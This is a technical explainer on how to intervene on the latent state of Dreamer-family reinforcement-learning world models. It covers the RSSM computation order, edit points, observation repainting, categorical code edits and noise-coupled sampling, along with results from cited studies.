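# Intervening on the latent state of Dreamer-style world models

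## How a Dreamer agent forms its state and acts on it

Dreamer is a family of reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward in environments such as a video game or a simulated robot body. Danijar Hafner and collaborators published the first version in 2019. A Dreamer agent has three neural networks. The world model predicts how the agent's situation will change under its actions, the critic estimates how much reward a situation will lead to, and the actor chooses the actions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in the *Nature* paper *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that the third version, DreamerV3, handles more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, including collecting diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations.

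The actor's only input is a latent state, a vector of numbers that the world model computes from the images and actions so far. A researcher can therefore change this vector by hand and observe what the agent does. For example, if an agent in a maze turns left at a junction, the cause might be a wall in the current frame or something it passed twenty steps ago, and overwriting the right part of the state can help tell these apart. The same-looking edit has different effects depending on when in the computation the researcher makes it, so the order of the computation matters.

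### One step, in order

Dreamer versions 1 to 3 all use a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, designed it for an earlier agent, PlaNet. Its state has two parts. The deterministic state $h_t$ is a recurrent memory, a running summary of the episode. The stochastic state $z_t$ is a sampled code for the current scene. When step $t$ begins, the agent holds the previous memory, the previous code and the action it has just taken, and a new observation $x_t$ is about to enter. The equations are:

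1. Memory: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$
2. Posterior: $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$
3. Prior: $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$
4. Actor: $a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)$

The sign $\sim$ means that the agent draws the value at random from a distribution. The posterior is the distribution of the code given the memory and the current observation. The prior is the distribution the model predicts for the same code from the memory alone. In DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, the network outputs unnormalized scores, called logits, for each of the two, and the code is a sample from the categorical distributions that the logits define. While acting, the agent uses only the posterior's sample.

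The right-hand side of the first equation contains nothing from time $t$, so the memory $h_t$ does not depend on the current camera frame. Information from that frame can reach the actor at step $t$ only through $z_t$. If a door opens between one frame and the next, $h_t$ may contain a prediction that it would open, but only $z_t$ can carry the information that it did. At the next step, $f$ uses $z_t$ to compute $h_{t+1}$, and from then on the memory can include the open door.

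Hafner and colleagues deliberately forced all information about the observations through the encoder's sampling step, because otherwise the model could have learned a deterministic shortcut from input image to reconstructed image. They split the state into deterministic and stochastic parts because a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a purely stochastic one has trouble retaining information for more than a few steps. In their experiments, PlaNet needed both parts to plan well.

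The Dreamer papers give the actor both parts of the state as input, as does PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, a guide to the implementation in the TorchRL library. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, instead writes Dreamer's policy as a function of $h_t$ alone. Taken literally, that agent would respond to every frame one step late.

TorchRL stores $h_t$ under the key "belief" and $z_t$ under the key "state", so patching the "state" entry changes only $z_t$, whereas the Dreamer papers use "model state" to mean $h_t$ and $z_t$ together. The symbol $s_t$ refers to only the stochastic part in the PlaNet paper but to both parts in the later papers.

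### What else reads the state

Four other components take $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input. The decoder reconstructs the observation, the reward head predicts the current reward, and the continue head predicts whether the episode goes on. The critic predicts the return, which is the discounted sum of future rewards. The actor doesn't use any of their outputs when it chooses actions, so deleting all four from a trained agent would not change its behavior.

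The decoder is still useful for editing the state because it turns an edited state back into a picture, but that picture is weak evidence of how the edit affects the actor. The decoder and the actor are separate networks that read the same vector, and they may depend on different parts of it. An edit can therefore change the picture without changing the action, or change the action without changing the picture. Some recent variants don't produce a picture at all. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3, which reconstructs the current observation, with R2-Dreamer, which instead trains its latent state to match the encoder's embedding of that observation.

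*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), the DreamerV2 paper, holds the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so training those two networks does not alter the state representation. In DreamerV3, the reward and value predictions have some influence on it. To find out how much, Hafner and colleagues blocked either those task-specific learning signals or the reconstruction signal on 14 tasks, and found that performance depended mostly on reconstruction.

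So the state largely describes the agent's sensor input, including much that may be useless for the task. Even if a researcher can find a fact in the state by decoding it or training a classifier on it, the actor may not use that fact. This is the main reason to edit the state rather than only read it.

### The imagined rollout

The actor learns in sequences of states that the world model generates by itself. In such an imagined rollout there are no observations. It goes like this:

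1. Start from a state that the model computed, with the posterior, on a stretch of recorded experience.
2. Sample an action from the actor.
3. Compute the next $h$ with $f$, exactly as in the acting loop.
4. Sample the next $z$ from the prior, because there is no frame for the encoder to read.
5. Repeat, for 15 steps in DreamerV2 and to a horizon of 16 in DreamerV3.

No images are necessary at any point, which makes the procedure cheap. DreamerV2 runs 2,500 such sequences in parallel on one graphics processor.

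The reward head, continue head and critic do their work here. For each imagined step, DreamerV3 computes an estimate of the return that blends predicted rewards with the critic's own values:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, c_t\,\big[\,v_t + \lambda\,(G_{t+1} - v_t)\,\big]$$

Here $G_t$ is the estimated return for step $t$, $r_t$ the predicted reward, $c_t$ the predicted continuation, $v_t$ the critic's value and $\gamma = 0.997$ the discount factor. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the estimate puts on later imagined steps. At the last imagined state, the estimate uses the critic's value in place of the rewards beyond the horizon. Training then makes an action more probable if its estimated return is above the critic's value for that state, and less probable if it is below. An extra term rewards randomness in the actor's choices so that the actor keeps exploring.

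For this to produce a good actor, the prior has to generate states like the ones the posterior will supply in real use. One of the world model's training losses sees to that:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t))\ \|\ p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. The operator sg blocks gradients to the posterior, so this loss trains only the prior. A second loss, with a tenth of the weight, holds the prior fixed instead and pulls the posterior toward it, which makes the codes easier to predict. Each loss stops affecting training when the KL divergence, summed over all the categorical variables in $z$, falls below the floor of 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

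Some mismatch between prior and posterior therefore remains after training. Oh (2026) notes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that Dreamer uses the same policy in imagination and in the environment, although the distributions of states differ. The actor trains mostly on states whose $z$ comes from the prior but acts only on states whose $z$ comes from the posterior.

### Acting takes one forward pass

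At the junction, the standard Dreamer agent computes $h_t$, samples $z_t$, runs the actor once and takes the resulting action, without first imagining both corridors and comparing them. In DreamerV3 the actor is a three-layer network. Hafner and colleagues describe sampling actions from it "without lookahead", or more explicitly "without lookahead planning" in their earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). Imagination influences these actions through the actor's weights, which were trained in imagination beforehand.

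PlaNet has the same kind of world model as Dreamer, but it has no actor or critic and plans when it acts. At every step it samples many candidate action sequences, runs each one through the latent model from the current state, and adds up the predicted rewards. It refits its sampling distribution to the best candidates and repeats the process several times. Then it carries out the first action of the resulting plan and starts over at the next observation. Murphy calls this decision-time planning and Dreamer's approach background planning. MuZero, an agent from the AlphaGo line, also plans at decision time, running a tree search through a learned model before each move.

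Dreamer moved planning into training without losing performance. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the first Dreamer, reports an average score of 823 on 20 simulated control tasks after five million environment steps, compared with 332 for PlaNet.

Editing PlaNet's state changes its action because the model now predicts different consequences, whereas the same kind of edit in Dreamer changes the action because the actor has a learned response to that kind of state. Dreamer does not predict the consequences of the edit before acting, so its action may not suit what the world model would predict from the edited state.

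One way to test this is to scramble the prior $p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$ in a trained Dreamer agent, which would ruin its imagined rollouts without changing how it acts in the environment. The same change would ruin PlaNet's plans. In TorchRL, the module with "prior" in its name also contains the recurrent update $f$, which the acting loop needs, so the test must leave $f$ intact.

There is at least one recent exception. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) describes an agent that keeps training during the test episode. As the agent moves through a maze, the method updates the world model on a mixture of the current episode and old training data, then improves the actor in imagination with the updated model. On the largest of the paper's two-dimensional mazes, this raised DreamerV3's score from 46.2 to 185.0.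 Each action still comes from a single pass through the actor, but the actor was last trained in imagination minutes ago instead of in a training run that ended long before. Edited and unedited runs of such an agent would soon have different weights, so a clean comparison would mean freezing the weights.

### Versions

The three RSSM-based versions represent $z_t$ differently. In PlaNet and the first Dreamer, it is a vector of continuous numbers sampled from a Gaussian distribution. DreamerV2 replaced this with several categorical variables, each of which takes one option from a fixed set. DreamerV3 kept the categorical variables and mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into their probabilities, so that no option ever has probability zero. The equations are the same in every version, but a small change to $z_t$ makes sense only in the Gaussian case. With categorical variables, the sampled option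 either changes or stays the same, so gradual changes have to be made to the logits.

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), replaces the recurrent design with two transformers. The first compresses video frames into continuous representations, and the second predicts those representations from past frames and actions. There is therefore no pair of $h_t$ and $z_t$ to edit. The policy still trains on imagined rollouts, but it reads the output at special "agent tokens" added to the second transformer. The rest of that network cannot attend to these tokens. The paper uses $h_t$ for the embedding at the agent tokens, not for the RSSM's memory.

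### Where an edit can go

An intervention overwrites one variable in the computation and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The idea comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The simplest kind, which *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) calls a hard intervention, fixes the variable to a single value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which builds a formal theory for interpretability research, generalizes this in two steps. A soft intervention replaces the variable's mechanism with another function, and an "interventional" replaces it with a function that may depend on the old mechanism.

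Work on Dreamer includes both hard and soft interventions. Copying in a donor state, a latent state recorded in another situation, is a hard intervention because it replaces the old value entirely. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to the memory is a soft intervention because the new mechanism outputs whatever $f$ would have produced, plus $v$.

An intervention leaves every other mechanism running as before, but it can change the values of other variables. Each time step has its own $h$ and $z$. If we overwrite $z_5$, the function $f$ stays the same but receives a different input, so it gives a different $h_6$. These later changes are part of the intervention's effect. The diagram shows where we can make an edit.

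```
ACTING LOOP, STEP t

h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}
            |
            v
    sequence model f
            |
            v
   (B) --> h_t -----------------------------+
            |                               |
            v                               v
 x_t --> encoder q --> logits --> z_t --> actor --> a_t
  ^                      ^         ^
 (A)                    (C)       (D)

IMAGINED ROLLOUT, STEP t

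   (B) --> h_t -----------------------------+
            |                               |
            v                               v
         prior p ----> logits --> z_t --> actor --> a_t
                         ^         ^
                        (C)       (E)

In both, h_t, z_t and a_t then enter f to give h_{t+1}.
```

At A the researcher changes the observation, for instance by painting an object out of the frame, and lets the encoder produce a new code. At B the researcher edits the memory, at C the logits before sampling, and at D the sampled code. At E the researcher edits the code inside an imagined rollout, and can hold part of $z$ at a chosen value from step to step to see what the model predicts. A researcher can add a vector at B or C, and in the first Dreamer also at D.

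Edits at A, C and D cannot affect $h_t$, because the model has already computed it. They affect the memory one step later, through $f$. An edit at B can affect the action in two ways, because the actor reads $h_t$ directly and the encoder uses it to encode the current frame. If the researcher overwrites $h_t$ before the encoder runs, the action reflects both effects, but if the researcher does so after $z_t$ has been sampled, the action at that step reflects only the direct one. Overwriting $h_t$ after sampling amounts to intervening on both variables, with $z_t$ held at its original value. Both experiments are legitimate, but they can give different answers, and "we replaced the hidden state" could describe either.

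Some relatives of Dreamer lack the second route. Burchi and colleagues note that variants built on transformers or structured state-space models often use an encoder that reads only the current observation. With such an encoder, editing the memory does not change the current code.

Random sampling makes it harder to compare an edited run with an unedited one. The agent samples both its code and its action, and in DreamerV3 the 1% uniform mixture applies to the actor as well, so two unedited runs from the same starting point can diverge. Researchers can compare the actor's action probabilities instead of single sampled actions, give both runs the same random draws, or repeat each run many times.

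The agent should also have stopped learning before its latent state is edited. DreamerV3 stores latent states in its replay buffer during data collection and later uses them to initialize the world model on replayed sequences, so an edit made during training could enter the training data.

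## Editing the observation and encoding it again

At point A in the diagram, the researcher replaces the observation $x_t$ with an altered version $x'_t$, keeps the memory $h_t$, and runs the rest of the step as usual:

$$z'_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x'_t), \qquad a'_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid h_t, z'_t)$$

The edit's effect on the actor is the difference between the actor's action probabilities under $z'_t$ and under the original $z_t$, averaged over several samples of each code.

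The researcher doesn't need to know which numbers in $z_t$ describe which object, because the encoder converts the edited observation $x'_t$ into a new code. If $x'_t$ could have occurred in the environment, the new code is probably similar to those the actor was trained on. Its combination with the memory $h_t$ may still be unusual, because $h_t$ comes from unedited frames.

### One frame, every later frame, or the whole history

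Suppose the agent has seen a ball on the left side of a room for several steps, and the researcher edits the image to put the ball on the right.

If the researcher repaints only frame 20, the memory $h_{20}$ still reflects a ball on the left, and the agent chooses its action at step 20 after seeing a single image that conflicts with that memory. At step 21 the camera shows the ball on the left again, but $f$ has already used $z'_{20}$ to compute $h_{21}$, so the real frame may conflict with the memory too.

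Repainting every frame from step 20 onward avoids the second conflict. The memory gradually fills with edited images, and the researcher can watch the agent's behavior over many steps. But the real ball hasn't moved, so the agent can walk through the painted ball and bump into the real one, which it can't see. In a simulator, the researcher could move the real ball instead, but this changes the environment as well as the image.

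The third option is to repaint every frame since the start of the episode and run the world model over the edited sequence. This gives a new memory $h'_{20}$, and the encoder draws the code from $q(z_{20} \mid h'_{20}, x'_{20})$. The memory and the image are now consistent about the ball. But $f$ also takes the previous action as input, so the researcher has to decide which actions to use. With the recorded actions, the two histories differ only in their images, but the agent may now walk toward an empty corner for no apparent reason. If the agent chooses new actions instead, it soon visits different places in the two runs, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the ball.

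### When the memory and the image disagree

In DreamerV2, a convolutional network first turns the image into an embedding, and a second network combines the embedding with $h_t$ to produce the posterior. The same image can therefore produce different codes after different histories. The KL loss that pulls the posterior toward the prior also limits how much the code takes from the image. Hafner and colleagues write that this makes the model more robust to novel inputs and encourages it to reuse information from earlier steps. The reconstruction loss opposes this limit, since the decoder can draw the ball in the right place only if the state includes its position. After a one-frame edit, the code might put the ball on the right, put it on the left, or leave its position uncertain.

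The KL divergence between posterior and prior measures the size of the disagreement:

$$D_t(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x)\ \|\ p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big] = \sum_i \sum_k q_{ik} \log \frac{q_{ik}}{p_{ik}}$$

The double sum applies to categorical codes, where $q_{ik}$ is the posterior probability that variable $i$ takes option $k$ and $p_{ik}$ is the prior probability. For example, if the prior gives two options 90% and 10% and the edited image reverses these probabilities, that variable adds about 1.76 nats to the gap. Unedited frames also produce a gap, because they usually contain some information the prior did not predict, so the number to report is $D_t(x'_t) - D_t(x_t)$, with the same $h_t$ in both terms.

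Using this KL divergence as a measure of surprise goes back at least to *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018). Developmental psychologists infer what infants expect from how long the infants look at an event, and the paper treats a model's KL divergence as the counterpart of looking time.

A small gap after an edit is harder to interpret than a large one. The memory may have already predicted the edited image, the encoder's output may have followed the memory despite the image, or the code may not represent the object at all. If the posteriors for $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are the same, the edit never reached the actor, so an unchanged action is no evidence that the actor ignores the ball. The researcher can then encode both images again with an empty memory, $h_0$. If the posteriors now differ, the memory had kept the edit from changing the posterior.

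Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, use an empty memory in a similar way. Their test flags an observation as novel when this inequality fails:

$$D_t(x_t) \le \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_0)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,q(z_t \mid h_0, x_t)\big]$$

The last term measures how much the code changes when the encoder loses its memory. In MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds, this term started low and rose during training as the model learned to use the history. So a trained encoder depends on its memory as well as the image, which may reduce the effect of an edit on the code.

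### A moved ball and a missing key

The ball is a good case for this method because all three versions can express the change, and the researcher can check whether the actor's probabilities move toward the right side of the room. A useful control is to repaint the ball in its original place, since any shift in the action then comes from the painting itself.

The encoder can be very sensitive to details that a person would not notice. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) searched for tiny pixel changes that would make the encoder produce the same output as it does for a different image. In R2-Dreamer, on a task where an arm reaches for a target, they could shift the encoded state toward that of a different situation without moving the arm or target in the image. They optimized the pixels with full access to the model's weights, so ordinary painting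 errors should have much less effect. Still, the code for an edited image may not match what the image visibly shows.

Suppose the agent picked up a key at step 5 and reaches a locked door at step 30. The researcher wants to know whether it would still go to the door without the key. If the environment doesn't display what the agent is carrying, the frame at step 30 looks the same with or without the key, so there is nothing to edit. Painting a key on the floor would change whether there is a key in the room, not whether the agent is carrying one. Editing all the later frames doesn't help either, because the agent picked up the key before them.

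Only the full-history version can make this change. The researcher would go back to step 5, remove the pickup action, leave the key on the floor in the following frames, and replay the episode up to the door. If the pickup action stayed, the history would contain a new conflict, because the agent would pick up the key but the key would stay where it was. At step 30, the original and edited runs then have identical images but different memories.

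The video-model benchmark *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) includes a physical example of the same limit. Deleting, moving or rescaling an object changes the first frame of a scene, but changing only its mass does not.

The environment's display determines which facts are out of view. Crafter, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft, includes the inventory in the observation, so a researcher can edit it like any other object. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this with an agent that has no memory and no explicit world model. They added and removed diamonds and the iron pickaxes needed to mine them. In 95.61% of the states they tested, the critic's value was highest when both were present. The object edit is clean, but the experiment measured the critic's estimates rather than the agent's actions.

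### What studies of Dreamer agents have measured

No published study appears to move, remove or recolor an object in a Dreamer agent's frame and report how the agent's action probabilities change. Existing studies measure either the gap between the posterior and the prior after object changes, or actions and returns after other kinds of edits.

The novelty-detection study is the closest on the first count. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained DreamerV2 agents in ordinary environments, then ran each for 300 episodes in altered versions without further training. They altered the environments themselves, so some changes affected the dynamics as well as the image. The table gives some of the results. AUC measures how well the gap alone separates altered from normal observations, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The delay is the average number of steps from the first visible sign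 of the change until the full test flagged it.

| Environment and change | AUC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars invisible | ≥ 0.99 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Freeway, cars recolored | ≥ 0.99 | ≤ 0.01 |
| Seaquest, enemies disabled | 0.962 | 0.202 |
| MiniGrid, door gone | 0.940 | 0.120 |
| Kangaroo, floors swapped | 0.787 | 9.9 |
| Boxing, one arm | 0.708 | 52.6 |

The false positive rate was at most 1% in the unaltered Atari and robot-control environments. Removing or recoloring a prominent object usually produces a large gap immediately, while subtler changes can go unflagged for many steps.

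A large gap can also mean that the image is unfamiliar, rather than that it contradicts the memory. In another MiniGrid experiment, the test kept flagging the back of a door that had always been there but that the agent had rarely faced during training. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91. The full-history edit can help distinguish the two cases, because if the gap stays large even after a history of edited frames, the image is probably unfamiliar.

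*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) found that the gap also grew with the intensity of noise injected into DreamerV3's observations in the driving simulator CARLA and in Safety Gymnasium. The paper also introduced a version of the agent that rejects a badly corrupted frame and acts on the world model's own prediction instead. Editing a frame could have no effect on such an agent, because the edited frame might never enter its state.

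In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four Dreamer-family agents with small pixel changes. In one condition, they chose the changes to maximize the KL divergence between posterior and prior. Each agent's score is its average return across perturbation sizes, including zero, as a fraction of the maximum. On four robot-control tasks, the original Dreamer scored 0.585 with every frame attacked, 0.803 with every second frame attacked and 0.950 with every fourth. Random noise on every fourth frame gave 0.966, so the agent recovered almost completely when it had three clean frames between attacks.

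Attacking the first half of the episode did more damage than attacking the second half (0.748 against 0.802). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the recurrent memory. That may be part of the cause, but a robot that has fallen over also has to get up again, and returns don't show how much of the damage comes from a corrupted memory and how much from a bad physical position.

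Their results also show that the size of the gap poorly predicts its effect on behavior. Across 80 combinations of agent and task, maximizing the gap was the most damaging attack in only 4. Lowering the critic's value estimate was the most damaging in 32, even though that estimate is not an input to the actor. Presumably those pixel changes moved the shared latent state in a direction that also affected the actor.

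Two experiments do measure effects on actions. In a smaller analysis, Zhang and colleagues covered one patch at a time in the twentieth frame of a reaching task and recorded how much the actor's mean action changed. This is similar to editing an object in one frame, except that it hides whatever is in the patch instead of moving or removing a chosen object. Across the four agents, only 3.0% to 3.7% of the total effect fell inside the target region. However, the target fills only a small part of the image, and the analysis covered one frame of one task.

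The other is *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which searched automatically for damaging pixel changes and reports how often they flipped DreamerV3's actions. The rate was 0.660 across 26 Atari games and 0.800 across 20 control tasks. A random search over attack settings reached 0.721 on the control tasks but reduced reward only about half as much (0.352 against 0.682, on a normalized scale). An agent can apparently change its actions often without a matching loss of reward, so neither measure can replace the other. The perturbations continued through the episode, so they changed the memory as well as the current code.

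Edits to whole scenes have been evaluated only by their effect on returns. *VIGOR* (2026) reports that DreamerV3 does much worse when the background color, lighting or camera position changes strongly.

Outside the Dreamer family, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes an object from a driving model's camera image, leaves the record of the car's own motion unchanged, reruns the model and measures how far the planned trajectory moves. The same procedure would work for Dreamer, with $h_t$ in place of the motion record and action probabilities in place of the trajectory.

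### Interpreting a change in the action

If moving the ball changes the action and repainting it in place does not, the agent as a whole responds to the ball's apparent position. Such edits can reveal dependencies that other methods miss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) discusses Pong agents that used the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball was. Maps of the important image regions looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles, but researchers exposed the dependency by hiding the opponent or changing its behavior. None of the agents tested was a Dreamer, but the same kind of edit would work on one.

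The result does not show how the edit produced the response inside the agent. In a one-frame edit, the first changed action must have come through $z_t$, but moving the ball may change many of the categorical variables in $z_t$, including ones that describe the ball's distance from a wall or the floor it used to cover. The actor may respond to any of them. From the next step on, and throughout a full-history edit, both $h$ and $z$ differ from the original run, so either could be responsible.

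Separating them requires changing the latent state directly. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies this kind of change in a recurrent world model. The re-encoded state is a useful reference for such experiments because it is what the model computes from the edited observation.

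## Editing the stochastic state

Repainting the ball changes the code, but the encoder determines which parts change. To change a particular part, the researcher has to edit $z_t$ directly (point D in the diagram) or edit the logits from which the model samples it (point C). Neither edit changes $h_t$.

### A code made of categories

In DreamerV2 the code consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 options each. Each variable is a one-hot vector, with one number equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The variables laid end to end form a vector of 1,024 numbers, 32 of which are 1. In DreamerV3 the number of options per variable grows with the model, from 16 at 12 million parameters to 96 at 400 million.

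Each variable's options have no order, so option 7 is no closer to option 8 than to option 30. Training also doesn't tie each fact to a single variable. The reconstruction loss depends on the whole code together with $h_t$, so a trained model may store the ball's position in one variable, split it across three, or repeat it in ten.

Some facts cannot fit into one variable. A variable with 16 options carries at most 4 bits, and the exact position of a pixel in a 64 × 64 image takes 12 bits, so storing it requires at least three variables. Storing the same fact in several variables can also help the decoder, because if the model samples an unlikely option for one variable, the others still carry the fact. The KL loss discourages this when the fact is surprising, because it sums the gap between posterior and prior over all the variables, and each extra copy raises the total. Copies of a fact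 that the memory already predicts add almost nothing to the loss. Information about a ball that has been in view for ten steps may therefore be spread over more variables than information about one that has just rolled in.

The model samples each variable independently, given $h_t$ and the image. The prior also samples them independently, but from $h_t$ alone. Hafner and colleagues chose this design for the prior because it makes sampling fast in imagination. Any agreement between variables must therefore come from their probabilities, and a manual edit can easily break it.

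### Overwriting, resampling and copying

The most direct edit is to overwrite a sampled category. The researcher picks variable $i$, sets its current option $k$ to 0 and sets another option $m$ to 1. The result should stay one-hot because the actor has only received one-hot codes. Adding a vector to $z_t$ would produce fractional codes. During training, Hafner and colleagues add the probabilities to the sample and subtract them again so that gradients can pass through, but the two terms cancel and the value stays one-hot.

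The effect of such a swap on the next layer is simple. DreamerV3 passes $z_t$ through a linear embedding on its way into the recurrent update, and a linear map of a one-hot code is a sum of learned vectors, one for each active option. Overwriting variable $i$ replaces one of the 32 vectors in that sum:

$$\Delta = W_{i,m} - W_{i,k}$$

The actor's first layer works the same way with its own weights. If its vectors for options $k$ and $m$ are nearly equal, the swap will barely affect the current action. The researcher can compare the vectors before running anything.

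Overwriting a single variable can give a misleading null result in DreamerV3. The 1% uniform mixture applies to each variable separately, so the chance that at least one of the 32 is drawn from the uniform part is $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 27%. The actor has therefore trained on many codes that contain a randomly chosen value, and it may have learned to tolerate one. If the action doesn't change after one swap, the actor may be tolerating the edit, or other variables may encode the same information.

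A researcher can make smaller edits by changing the logits and resampling. Adding 2.3 to one option's logit multiplies its odds against every other option by about ten, before the uniform mixture is applied. The actor still receives a one-hot sample, so the edit changes how often it receives each code. As with a repainted frame, the researcher compares the actor's action probabilities before and after the edit, averaged over many samples of the code.

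Editing the logits cannot guarantee that DreamerV3 samples a chosen category if the model applies the uniform mixture after the edit. With 16 options per variable, no option's probability can exceed about 99.06%. Even if the researcher pushes all 32 variables as hard as possible toward a chosen code, the model will sample that exact code only about 74% of the time, whereas overwriting the sample produces it every time.

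The remaining option is to copy $z$ from a donor state. For example, the researcher might have stored the code from an earlier visit to the same room, when the ball was on the right. All 32 variables of the donor code come from one real situation, so they are consistent with each other, but they may not be consistent with the recipient's memory, $h$. The encoder computed them using the donor's $h$, and the decoder and actor learned to read $z$ and $h$ together, so the same code may mean something else when paired with a different $h$. The best donors are therefore states with a history close to the recipient's.

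A researcher can also copy only some of the 32 variables to find out which ones matter, though testing every subset would take more than four billion runs. Copying one variable at a time may do nothing if the fact is spread across several, even when copying all 32 changes the action. It also helps to copy all but one variable and check whether the action still changes.

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a donor edit to DreamerV3's logits during imagined rollouts. Their model has 32 variables with 16 options each, for a total of 512 logits. It processed 64 real frames and then imagined four steps. At the next step, they replaced the prior's logits with posterior logits computed from the real frame for that step, applied the usual uniform mixture, and sampled. They left the rollout's $h$ unchanged.

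After the replacement, the decoded image matched the real one more closely. In Crafter, the accuracy of the map tiles rose by 2.71 percentage points. The terrain score rose by 1.06 in the platform game CoinRun, and the overlap between predicted and real outlines rose by 0.52 in Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole. All three confidence intervals lie above zero. The same replacement in STORM, a world model that keeps its history in a transformer, gained 8.32 points in Crafter. DreamerV3's gains may have been smaller because its decoder takes much of the picture from $h$, which the edit did not change.

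The donor code was not always the best edit. In Cartpole, an edit that Yao and colleagues trained to reduce image error gained 2.57 points, about five times as much as the donor code. The scores are based on the predicted image, and both runs followed the same fixed actions, so the experiment does not measure how the actor would have responded.

The edits in Crafter were also large, moving the logits by an average Euclidean distance of 73.6, or about 3.3 per logit in root-mean-square terms. DreamerV3 computes in a 16-bit number format, so rounding can change the size of very small edits. Yao and colleagues therefore checked the size of their control edits after rounding.

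### From the edited code to the next observation

Suppose the researcher changes the code at step 20 to $z'_{20}$, which represents the ball as being on the right. The actor receives $z'_{20}$ with the original $h_{20}$, so any change in its action probabilities at that step comes from the code alone.

The recurrent update then computes $h'_{21} = f(h_{20}, z'_{20}, a'_{20})$. If the edit changed the action, the new memory differs because both the code and the action entering $f$ have changed. The new action may also alter the next camera frame. The researcher can remove these complications by carrying out the original action $a_{20}$ in both runs. If the environment's randomness is also the same, the two runs then receive the same frame $x_{21}$ and differ only in their memories.

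Frame $x_{21}$ still shows the ball on the left, as it does after a one-frame repaint. It can correct the edit, though perhaps not completely, because the encoder also reads the altered memory $h'_{21}$. Computing the gap $D_{21}(x_{21})$ between posterior and prior once with $h'_{21}$ and once with $h_{21}$ indicates how strongly the frame conflicts with the altered memory. An imagined rollout has no new frames to correct the edit, and in the DreamerV3 rollouts of Yao and colleagues, the effect persisted mostly through $h$.

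### Sharing the random draws

Without precautions, random sampling can obscure the effect of an edit. Suppose each of the 32 variables gives 95% probability to one option. Two independent samples from this distribution will agree on all 32 variables only about 4% of the time. If the researcher edits the logits and resamples, almost every edited code will differ from the original in variables whose logits weren't edited.

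Noise coupling solves this by using the same random draws in both runs. It relies on a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For each option $k$ of a variable, the program draws a random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 and computes $g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$, which follows a Gumbel distribution. It then selects

$$z = \arg\max_k\,(\log p_k + g_k)$$

This selects option $k$ with probability $p_k$. All the randomness is in the numbers $g_k$, so the researcher can store them and reuse them with the edited probabilities $p'_k$.

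For example, suppose a variable has probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its stored draws are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Adding each draw to the log of its probability gives −0.31, −0.70 and −1.30, so the model selects the first option. If an edit swaps the first two probabilities, the sums become −1.00, −0.01 and −1.30, and the model selects the second option. With other draws, the same edit might not change the selection. If an edit leaves a variable's probabilities unchanged, the selected option always stays the same.

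Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proved a stronger property, which they call counterfactual stability. If the original run selected option $i$, the edited run can switch to option $j$ only if the edit raised $j$'s probability by a larger factor than $i$'s. The proof takes two lines. For $i$ to win before the edit and $j$ to win after it, we need

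$$\log p_i + g_i > \log p_j + g_j \quad\text{and}\quad \log p'_j + g_j > \log p'_i + g_i$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the random draws and leaves $p'_j / p_j > p'_i / p_i$.

Other ways of sharing randomness lack this property. A common sampling method gives each option a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then selects the option whose segment contains a single uniform draw. An edit might change the probabilities of three options from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. A draw of 0.8 would select the third option before the edit and the second after it, even though the edit halved both of their probabilities. Both methods sample from the correct distributions and give the same average effect over many draws, but they pair individual runs differently.

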